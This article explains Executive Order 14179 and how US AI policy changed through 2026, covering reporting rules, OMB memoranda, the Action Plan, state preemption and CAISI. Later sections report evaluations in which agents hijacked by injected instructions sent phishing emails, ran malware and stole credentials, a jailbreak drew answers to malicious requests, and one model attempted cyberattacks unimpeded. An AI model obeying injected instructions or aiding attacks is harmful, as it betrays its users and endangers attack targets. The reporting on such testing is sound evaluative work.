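# Executive Order 14179 and the Trump administration's reset of US AI policy

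## What the January 2025 order said and what it replaced

Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is a two-page directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that President Donald Trump signed on 23 January 2025, three days into his second term. It made "global AI dominance" the stated aim of US policy, gave White House officials 180 days to write an AI Action Plan, and started a review of what federal agencies had done under Executive Order 14110, which his predecessor, Joe Biden, had signed in October 2023. Biden's order had put safety testing near the center of federal AI policy, and Trump had campaigned on repealing it. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government review of some advanced models before release. The Congressional Research Service found some of its tasks similar to those in Biden's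 order.

An executive order (EO) is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can set priorities, assign tasks and deadlines, and direct how officials use powers that Congress has already given them. It cannot create new powers or appropriate money, and it cannot by itself oblige a private company to do anything. An agency can impose obligations on companies through regulation, but typically only if Congress has passed a law authorizing that kind of regulation (Charlie Bullock, 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*). A later president can revoke an order with a signature, but the work that agencies did under it is harder to undo. Published reports are already public, and a final regulation stays in force until the agency repeals it, usually after public notice and comment. So when Trump revoked Biden's order, he still had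 to decide what to do about fifteen months of agency work.

### What Biden's order required

EO 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *AI tug-of-war*, counted 150 distinct requirements on more than 50 federal bodies. Very few of these requirements extended to private companies.

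The most important requirement that Biden's order placed on companies was in section 4.2, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size would need about twelve days at full capacity to perform 10^26 operations.

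Companies over the reporting threshold had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), how they protected those weights, and the results of "red-teaming", which is structured testing to find a system's flaws and dangerous capabilities. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of tools to influence real or virtual events. Section 4.2 required these disclosures but did not make companies wait for approval before training or releasing a model.

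The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president broad powers to keep American industry able to support national defense, including the power to demand information from companies. Biden relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to direct Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models.

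The rest of the order set requirements for federal agencies. NIST had 270 days to write voluntary guidelines for companies on developing and testing AI safely. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are managed, had to issue rules for the government's own use of AI. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer. Where AI affected people's rights or safety, agencies also had to apply minimum safeguards, such as checking data quality, testing for discrimination and offering human review of adverse decisions. Biden also discouraged agencies from imposing blanket bans on generative AI, which suggests the order was not purely restrictive.

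Much of this was complete when Biden left office, as IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* noted. The unfinished items were mostly those that would have bound companies. The table draws on Baker McKenzie's analysis and on *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer by David Robusto of the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

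| Task under EO 14110 | Whom it bound | State on 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and clusters | Companies | One mandatory survey in January 2024; permanent rule proposed but not final |
| Cloud providers' reports on foreign training runs | Companies | Rule proposed in January 2024 but not final |
| NIST guidance on generative AI risks | Nobody; voluntary | Published |
| NIST report on labeling and detecting synthetic content | Nobody; voluntary | Published November 2024 |
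| OMB memoranda on using and buying AI | Agencies | In force |
| Pilot program giving researchers computing power and data | National Science Foundation | Running, with an end date of January 2026 |

### Two orders, three days apart

Trump revoked EO 14110 with EO 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. EO 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), lists 78 Biden-era actions for revocation, including EO 14110 at section 2(ggg). Its opening section criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate rules but does not mention AI. Kevin Frazier's *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (2025), written on 21 January, reported that Trump had not yet announced an AI order of his own. Trump issued EO 14179 on 23 January.

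EO 14148 had already revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 when Trump signed EO 14179 on 23 January 2025, though people often credit the revocation to the later order. Section 5 of EO 14179 therefore refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Trump confirmed this sequence in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025.

No operative clause of EO 14179 revokes anything. The order set up a procedure by which agencies might later withdraw earlier actions. It is easy to misread because its purpose section includes the sentence "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", and section 5 is headed "Implementation of Order Revocation".

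EO 14148 had already directed the heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything done under the 78 actions it revoked and to "rescind, replace, or amend" it as appropriate. EO 14179 assigned the AI part of that review to technology and security officials and gave them a test to apply.

### The text of EO 14179, section by section

Section 1, which states the order's purpose, credits American leadership in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit. It says that to keep that lead, the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order does not define either phrase or give an example.

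Section 2 states the policy in one sentence, which commits the country to keeping and extending its "global AI dominance" for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing. Everything later in the order refers back to this sentence. Its wording is vague, so officials have very wide discretion in deciding whether Biden-era guidance is an obstacle to "dominance".

Section 3 borrows the definition of AI from an existing statute, the same one Biden used.

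Section 4 required the president's science and technology assistant, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and the national security adviser to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days, by 22 July 2025. They had to coordinate with the president's economic and domestic policy assistants, the OMB director and whichever agency heads they thought relevant. The order did not specify what the plan should cover, beyond requiring it to achieve the policy in section 2.

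Section 5 required the same three officials to review "immediately" all policies, regulations, orders and other actions that agencies had taken under EO 14110, and to identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with" the new policy or present obstacles to it. Agency heads then had to "suspend, revise, or rescind" those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. Where that would take time, agencies were to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The order set no deadline for finishing the review and did not require the officials to publish their findings.

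Section 5 separately gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise two of its memoranda as needed to fit the new policy. M-24-10 covered how agencies use AI, and M-24-18 covered how they buy it. OMB issued replacements that April.

Under the general provisions in Section 6, the order leaves agencies' statutory authority intact, applies only as far as existing law and appropriations permit, and creates no right enforceable in court against the government. Companies therefore could not sue under the order if an agency kept Biden-era guidance, nor could advocacy groups if an agency dropped it. These standard provisions appear word for word in Biden's order, although Baker McKenzie wrote that the two orders share only the definition of AI.

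The word "safety" does not appear in EO 14179, and "safe" appears only once, where the order cites the title of Biden's order. This reflects a change in emphasis but has no legal effect, since EO 14179 neither forbade safety work nor instructed agencies to stop it. Agencies that wanted to continue such work would have to justify it as a contribution to competitiveness or national security.

### The reporting rule as a test case

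The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule shows how section 5 was meant to work, and also how little it sometimes had to do.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. It would have turned the one-off survey of January 2024 into a permanent requirement. Any company planning a training run above 10^26 operations within the next six months would have to notify BIS by email each quarter. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The questions had to cover the topics in Biden's order, including security measures and red-team results, but BIS could also ask about other topics. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds at the time, and that compliance would take them a combined 5,000 hours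 or so a year.

The proposal drew little press attention and only some controversy. The main legal objection predated it. In the months after Biden signed EO 14110, prominent Republicans had called the order's use of the Defense Production Act unlawful. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, made a similar case in its comment, arguing that BIS was using an emergency statute without an emergency. Bullock thought the legal objection weak. Congress has widened the act's definition of "national defense" to include areas such as critical infrastructure and energy, and presidents of both parties have used the act well outside weapons production. He conceded that the critics had a reasonable case on policy. The developers who commented did not oppose mandatory reporting itself and sought only adjustments. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI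 wanted the questions standardized and confined to national security.

Under section 5, the reviewers would first ask whether the proposal was an action taken under EO 14110. It plainly was, because BIS had cited section 4.2 of that order as its reason for acting and listed the order among its legal authorities. They would then ask whether the rule was, or might be, an obstacle to American dominance in AI, which is less clear. A paperwork duty on the leading American developers looks like a barrier, but BIS had defended the rule almost entirely on grounds of defense and competitiveness. It argued that the government needed to know which models existed, and how reliable and secure they were, so that the defense industry could build on them. That argument fits the policy sentence of EO 14179 quite well.

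If the officials had still judged the rule an obstacle, the Commerce Secretary would have had to suspend, revise or rescind it. Doing that to a final regulation takes work, and the interim exemptions are meant to cover the period until it is finished. But this rule was only a proposal, so no company yet owed a report under it, and Commerce could get the same result by not finalizing it.

Commerce's proposed reporting rule for advanced AI models probably lapsed without any announced decision under section 5. On 20 January, Trump froze pending regulations across the government, which, as ARI pointed out, paused the proposal before EO 14179 existed. Commerce appears never to have issued a final version or a formal notice of withdrawal. The AGORA database of AI policy documents lists the rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*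 (2024), as neither enacted nor finalized.

Trump's January orders left in place both the Defense Production Act and EO 13603, the 2012 order that gives Commerce the authority to collect information under the act. So Commerce could lawfully have sent developers another survey in February 2025, but the president no longer instructed it to.

### What survived at first

ARI judged that the revocation had limited immediate impact, and the early record supports this. NIST's published guidance had always been voluntary and remained available, so companies that used it as a benchmark could continue to do so. The AI Safety Institute, NIST's testing center, also continued for the time being because Commerce had created it under authority it already had.

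Some duties outlasted Biden's EO 14110. Agencies must still publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI because Congress required it in the Advancing American AI Act. The CIO Council's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) cited that statute, Biden's order and OMB's M-24-10 as the basis for the inventory. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still cites the statute, but it replaces Biden's order with EO 13960, a Trump order from December 2020, and M-24-10 with a new OMB memorandum.

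One entire Biden order on AI, EO 14141, also remained in force. Biden had signed it on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, to speed the construction of AI data centers on federal land. It was not on the list of 78 revocations, and the section 5 review did not cover it because that review was limited to actions taken under EO 14110. Trump also shared its aim of building more computing capacity in the United States. He revoked it in July 2025 with his own order on data center permits.

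## How the order was carried out in 2025, and the arguments over it

EO 14179 committed the United States to AI "dominance" without explaining what that would require. Vice President JD Vance gave the first public explanation on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit was part of a series of international meetings that had begun in Britain with AI safety as its theme. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". The law firm Mintz, in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), identified four priorities in the speech: American technology as the global standard, no excessive regulation, no ideological bias in AI systems, and growth that helps workers. According to The Washington Times (2025), Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such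 as power plants and chip factories.

Vance qualified this by saying that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window", as quoted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025). But the United States did not join the more than 60 nations that signed the summit's joint statement (Associated Press, 2025). The speech changed no rule, but it gave officials reviewing Biden-era policies a clearer idea of what the White House wanted.

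### The consultation on the plan

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had asked for public comments on the AI Action Plan five days before the speech. The comment period closed on 15 March, and NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses. Organizations filed about 755 of them, by IAPP's count, and individuals filed the rest. Nearly all of the individuals were worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work.

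Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI as its vice president for global affairs, suggested that AI developers could voluntarily share information with the government and let it test their models through a single federal "front door", perhaps a redesigned AI Safety Institute. In return, they would get protection from liability, including relief from state laws on the security of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Lehane counted 781 AI bills introduced in state legislatures that year, but conceded in a footnote that overriding state laws with federal law (preemption) would need an act of Congress. OpenAI also wanted to keep its freedom to train on copyrighted material, which most individual commenters objected to.

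Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, have NIST develop national security tests for powerful models, and give the testers classified computing facilities. It reported that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic thought the government first needed the capacity to gather evidence about the risks, and should eventually require such testing if that evidence showed critical risks. It also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

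Just Security, an online law and policy journal, compared these filings with others from civil society and business. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that hasty adoption would waste public money on "snake oil" tools, and wanted independent oversight of AI in national security. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked for whistleblower protections at frontier AI companies. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called current AI "fundamentally insecure and unreliable" in its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025). The group wanted the government to run simulated AI emergencies and make developers respond to them.

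Safety advocates wanted to keep the testing center, and so did the Center for Data Innovation, which wanted faster AI adoption and thought export controls were hurting American firms. It argued that without federal standards, states would write conflicting rules.

### New rules for the government's own AI

OMB finished its part of the work first. Its memorandum on how agencies use AI, M-25-21, is dated 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in EO 14179. OMB released M-25-22, on how agencies buy AI, at the same time. The two memoranda replaced Biden's M-24-10 and M-24-18.

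M-24-10 had required extra safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. The first was AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions affecting things like civil liberties, housing or employment, and the second was AI that could significantly affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. M-25-21 merges the two into "high-impact" AI. The basic test is much the same, since it still depends on whether an agency relies on the AI's output as a principal basis for a consequential decision. The table follows the comparison in Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

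| Safeguard | M-24-10 (Biden) | M-25-21 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Required | Required, with expected benefits, cost analysis and a signed acceptance of risk |
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Independent review | By the chief AI officer or an advisory board | By anyone in the agency who did not develop the system |
| Monitoring after deployment | Continuous, with regular re-evaluation | Required, with frequency and depth largely up to the agency |
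| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Plain-language public notice | Required | Dropped; agencies should consult users and the public |
| Discrimination | Agencies must look for it, reduce it and monitor for it | Agencies must document possible effects on civil rights |
| Opting out of an AI decision | Available for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
| Remedies | Human consideration and remedies | Remedies or appeals |
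| Small pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt from the full requirements if limited and centrally tracked |

The biggest losses are in the protections that applied before a decision went wrong. Medicare officials, for instance, planned to test AI in deciding whether to approve certain treatments in advance. If Medicare classed that system as high-impact, M-25-21 would require it to test the system and give patients a way to appeal. It would not require Medicare to search for discriminatory results, which M-24-10 did require.

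The waiver rules changed less than some accounts suggest. The new rules let a chief AI officer waive a safeguard that creates an "unacceptable impediment". Langevin describes the grounds for a waiver as more permissive for this reason, but M-24-10 contains the same phrase (text in AGORA's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*). M-24-10 also required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver, although Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) presents public disclosure of waivers as new.

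Both administrations told agencies to stop using risky AI that did not meet the minimum practices. Biden's deadline was 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year. M-25-21 reset it to April 2026, which gave systems that had missed the first deadline well over a year more to comply. Brookings also noted that the new list of presumed high-impact uses omits election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent.

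The purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, kept most of M-24-18, including its emphasis on competition and on avoiding dependence on a single vendor. According to Brookings, it added a ban on vendors training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. It also urged agencies to buy American AI and gave the General Services Administration 200 days to build an online library of contract language and other purchasing tools.

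Brookings found the continuity between the two pairs of memoranda more striking than the change. That seems right for chief AI officers, inventories and impact assessments, but less so for discrimination and public notice. How agencies apply the memoranda may matter more than the wording of either pair. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required under key federal AI authorities. A small agency that supervises offenders in Washington was still writing its waiver procedure when it published its compliance plan under M-25-21.

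### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It groups more than 90 recommended actions into three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers deregulation, open models, adoption and research. The second covers data centers, electricity, chip factories and cybersecurity, and the third covers exports, export controls and national security. The plan has no legal force of its own. Its text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains considerably more on safety than EO 14179, although it usually presents the subject as reliability or national security.

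**Interpretability, control and robustness.** The White House acknowledged in the plan that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It proposed a research program on three problems, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model's internal computations lead to its behavior. Control research seeks ways to keep a system within set limits, and adversarial robustness research aims to make models resist inputs designed to make them fail. The White House gave a military reason for the program, which was that commanders cannot rely on a system whose behavior they cannot predict. Safety researchers outside government want answers to the same questions for broader reasons.

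**Testing frontier models.** The plan assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, to evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" their developers for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The White House reasoned that because American companies led the field, the dangers in their models would preview what adversaries would soon have. CAISI would also examine foreign models for backdoors and other malicious behavior. But the plan did not propose requiring developers to submit models or allowing the government to delay a release.

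NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The plan directed NIST to remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST had published the framework in January 2023, before Biden signed EO 14110, so the review under section 5 of EO 14179 did not cover it. The edits would narrow the range of harms the framework discusses but leave the rest in place. Many organizations had praised the framework in the consultation, according to IAPP.

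**Biosecurity.** Some companies make DNA and other genetic material to order, and a malicious customer could order parts of a dangerous pathogen. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen the requested sequences and verify their customers. The White House wanted this requirement enforced instead of relying on "voluntary attestation", and it wanted a system for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Few other parts of the plan proposed firmer obligations for safety reasons.

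Trump signed three executive orders on the same day. Unlike the plan, they bind agencies. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* allows agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* speeds up approvals for data centers and their power supplies. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* sets up a Commerce Department program to sell packages of American chips, models and software abroad.

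### How burdensome was Biden's order?

Supporters of the reset thought Biden had treated AI more as a hazard than as an opportunity. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's Paris speech as a rejection of European precaution, and Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the move away from organizing policy around safety. The administration argued that Biden's requirements burdened developers. Vance also suggested in Paris that large companies sometimes ask for safety regulation because it protects them from competitors.

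Little in the record supports the first of these arguments as a description of January 2025. Companies had received one mandatory survey, and the permanent reporting rule was still a proposal. Commerce estimated that complying with the rule would take the whole industry roughly the work of two or three full-time employees. The rule would not have required companies to get permission to train or release a model.

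The Action Plan makes a more careful claim, that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is harder to refute because it is a prediction. Officials who received reports of dangerous capabilities might well have asked for powers to act on them, though new licensing powers would probably have needed legislation from Congress. The argument about incumbents is also stronger against a future licensing system than against the reporting rule, whose high threshold spared small companies and put the cost on the richest ones.

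Biden's order and M-24-10 directed agencies to check their own systems for discrimination, but neither set rules for the political content of private chatbots. Trump's July order on "woke" AI comes closer to doing so, because a developer that wants federal contracts has to satisfy officials that its model is neutral.

For many supporters, China mattered more than any of this. In the plan's introduction, excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the White House described a race in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad military benefits. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Lehane cited it as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. Anthropic's researchers found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious, so the company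 argued that the government needed to be able to test models quickly. These two readings of R1 are compatible. A few thousand hours of paperwork would hardly have erased the American lead, and the supply of chips and electricity probably mattered far more.

In the January reset, the government lost a way to compel information from developers that preferred not to share it. Critics said the reset took away the government's only early view of dangerous models. That is slightly too strong, because the AI Safety Institute still had voluntary agreements with companies, including Anthropic, which had used joint exercises with the American and British institutes to check its own findings on biological risk. Much of the loss also lay in the future, because the permanent rule had never taken effect, so both sides were mostly arguing about a system that Biden had started to build and Trump stopped.

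Another criticism was that the reset served industry. Technology executives and business groups praised the July plan in statements collected by The American Presidency Project, but the plan's omissions are better evidence for the criticism. IAPP identified three common requests from organizations that the plan did not take up: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. All three would have constrained companies in some way. But industry was not united, and Anthropic wanted more regulation of itself than the plan offered.

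### A warmer reception in July

EO 14179 had offered little to people who wanted the government to study AI risks, and some of them were pleasantly surprised by the plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised six areas of it, including the investment in interpretability, control and robustness. The group objected to the parts on "objective" language models and on withholding money from states with "onerous" AI rules, which it thought would turn AI oversight into a partisan fight.

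Anthropic called the plan's focus on misuse and future risks "appropriate and excellent" and commended its support for CAISI's testing. Anthropic still wanted a law requiring frontier developers to publish their safety tests and capability assessments. It also objected to the administration's recent decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, because the chip's memory bandwidth makes it particularly useful for running advanced models. Anthropic accused the administration of neglecting its own goal of dominance by allowing the sales.

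The plan was welcome because it gave federal testers a job and a reason for doing it. The January order, EO 14179, had done neither, so these reactions do not amount to approval of it. Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation both objected to limiting what states could do, and that became the main dispute of the following months.

### EO 14365 and state AI laws

With the federal reporting rule gone, most new obligations on AI companies came from the states. In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block these with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The House passed it in May as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium as "too blunt an instrument", although it preferred a single national standard to differing state laws. A later attempt to preempt state AI laws through the annual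 defense bill also failed.

The Action Plan, released three weeks after the Senate vote, was milder. It told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funds, but said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation.

Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with EO 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It opens by citing EO 14179, which it wrongly credits with revoking Biden's policy, and then applies the goal of dominance to the states. The order gave federal officials several tools:

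- A Justice Department task force would sue states over AI laws that it considered unconstitutional or in conflict with federal law.
- Commerce would publish a list of state laws it judged onerous, and states with such laws could lose access to some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override state ones.
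- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that force models to alter truthful outputs.
- White House advisers would draft a preemption bill for Congress, leaving alone state laws on child safety and on states' own use of AI, among others.

None of these tools lets the president cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge, the two commissions can act only within powers Congress has given them, and the funding condition works only on states that want the money. A general override requires an act of Congress, as OpenAI had acknowledged in March. Congress does not appear to have passed one by December 2026, so companies remain subject to state AI laws unless a court blocks them.

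## What happened to federal AI safety work

After Commerce let its reporting rule lapse, federal officials relied mostly on developers to volunteer information about AI models before release. NIST's small testing center, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), was the office that dealt with developers. Commerce renamed it CAISI in June 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after Trump told the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine reported in *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

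In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave AISI access to major new models before and after their public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* also describes joint research on measuring and reducing risks. AISI planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. NIST presented this testing as building on Biden's order, but the companies had signed voluntarily. They kept making models available for testing after Trump revoked the order.

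### Departures and new wording in early 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, left in early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump signed EO 14179. The order did not require her to go, and senior officials often leave when the presidency changes party.

NIST also dismissed some probationary employees, who have weaker job protection, during cuts across the federal government. By June, NIST's director, chief financial officer and chief counsel were all acting officials (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*). The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the "gutting of agencies" undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks. That criticism is about the wider staff cuts, which would probably have happened without EO 14179.

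A change in the terms for outside researchers is much more closely connected to the order. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent a revised agreement to members of AISI's research consortium, a group of outside organizations working with the institute. The earlier version had listed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness among the skills NIST wanted from members. In the new version, NIST dropped all three and asked members to prioritize reducing ideological bias, for the sake of human flourishing and economic competitiveness. That wording closely follows EO 14179, so whoever rewrote the agreement was probably working from the order. The new terms did not forbid members from studying safety on their own.

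### From AISI to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would stay within NIST, keep making voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

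AISI had a looser remit, which included exploratory research "across a range of risk areas". The word "demonstrable" matters because some of the dangers listed in Biden's order, such as a model evading human control, were still hard to demonstrate in mid-2025.

Lutnick also told the center to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a task closer to trade diplomacy than to measurement science. He credited Trump's direction in general and did not cite EO 14179, but he made "U.S. dominance of international AI standards" one of the center's aims.

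Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the renaming as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, thought it marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competitiveness. The center's later work supports Carson's view of continuity in its methods, but its choice of subjects supports Carvao's view that priorities changed.

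### Evaluations of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, including R1. It compared them with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Some were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more than the best DeepSeek model.

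The security results were starker. CAISI tested agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks, by exposing them to malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey these instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique meant to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

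Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements do not fully support those claims. The finding that DeepSeek's models cost more, for example, rests on one American model that was 35 percent cheaper at a similar level of performance. Refusal rates also matter less for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and a determined user can retrain the model to stop refusing. This applies to both DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was in the comparison.

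CAISI's report on a later DeepSeek model is harder to dismiss as advocacy. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a statistical method developed for exams, which treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

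pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas. DeepSeek V4 came out roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. Much of the difference comes from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose tasks were not public. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. The table shows some of the scores.

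| Benchmark | Subject | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| PortBench (not public) | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
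| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

V4 was close to the frontier in mathematics and science but far behind in cyber tasks and abstract reasoning, so the eight-month figure depends heavily on the mix of tests. CAISI also reported that V4 cost less to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding it could easily have left out if it were writing to please the White House.

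In July 2026, CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, within a week of its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access. They cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

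AISI could have run much the same test in 2024, with the same British partner. AISI and CAISI differ in which models they report on publicly. AISI published pre-release tests of American models, which it ran jointly with Britain. CAISI published at least six evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and autumn 2026, with American models included for comparison. The shift follows from the AI Action Plan, which asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and only indirectly from EO 14179.

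### More companies, few resources

In early May 2026, several more leading developers agreed to let CAISI test their models before release (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). Google, Microsoft and xAI had such agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The testing program was therefore wider than it had been under Biden, which is good evidence for Carson's view. Later that month, Commerce removed the section of its website describing these three agreements without explanation. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that testing continued.

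CAISI had very little money for this. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Transformer put CAISI's funding at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. On that count, the British institute had almost six times as much money. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also had more than three times the staff. Congress sets CAISI's appropriation, so EO 14179 did not cause the small budget.

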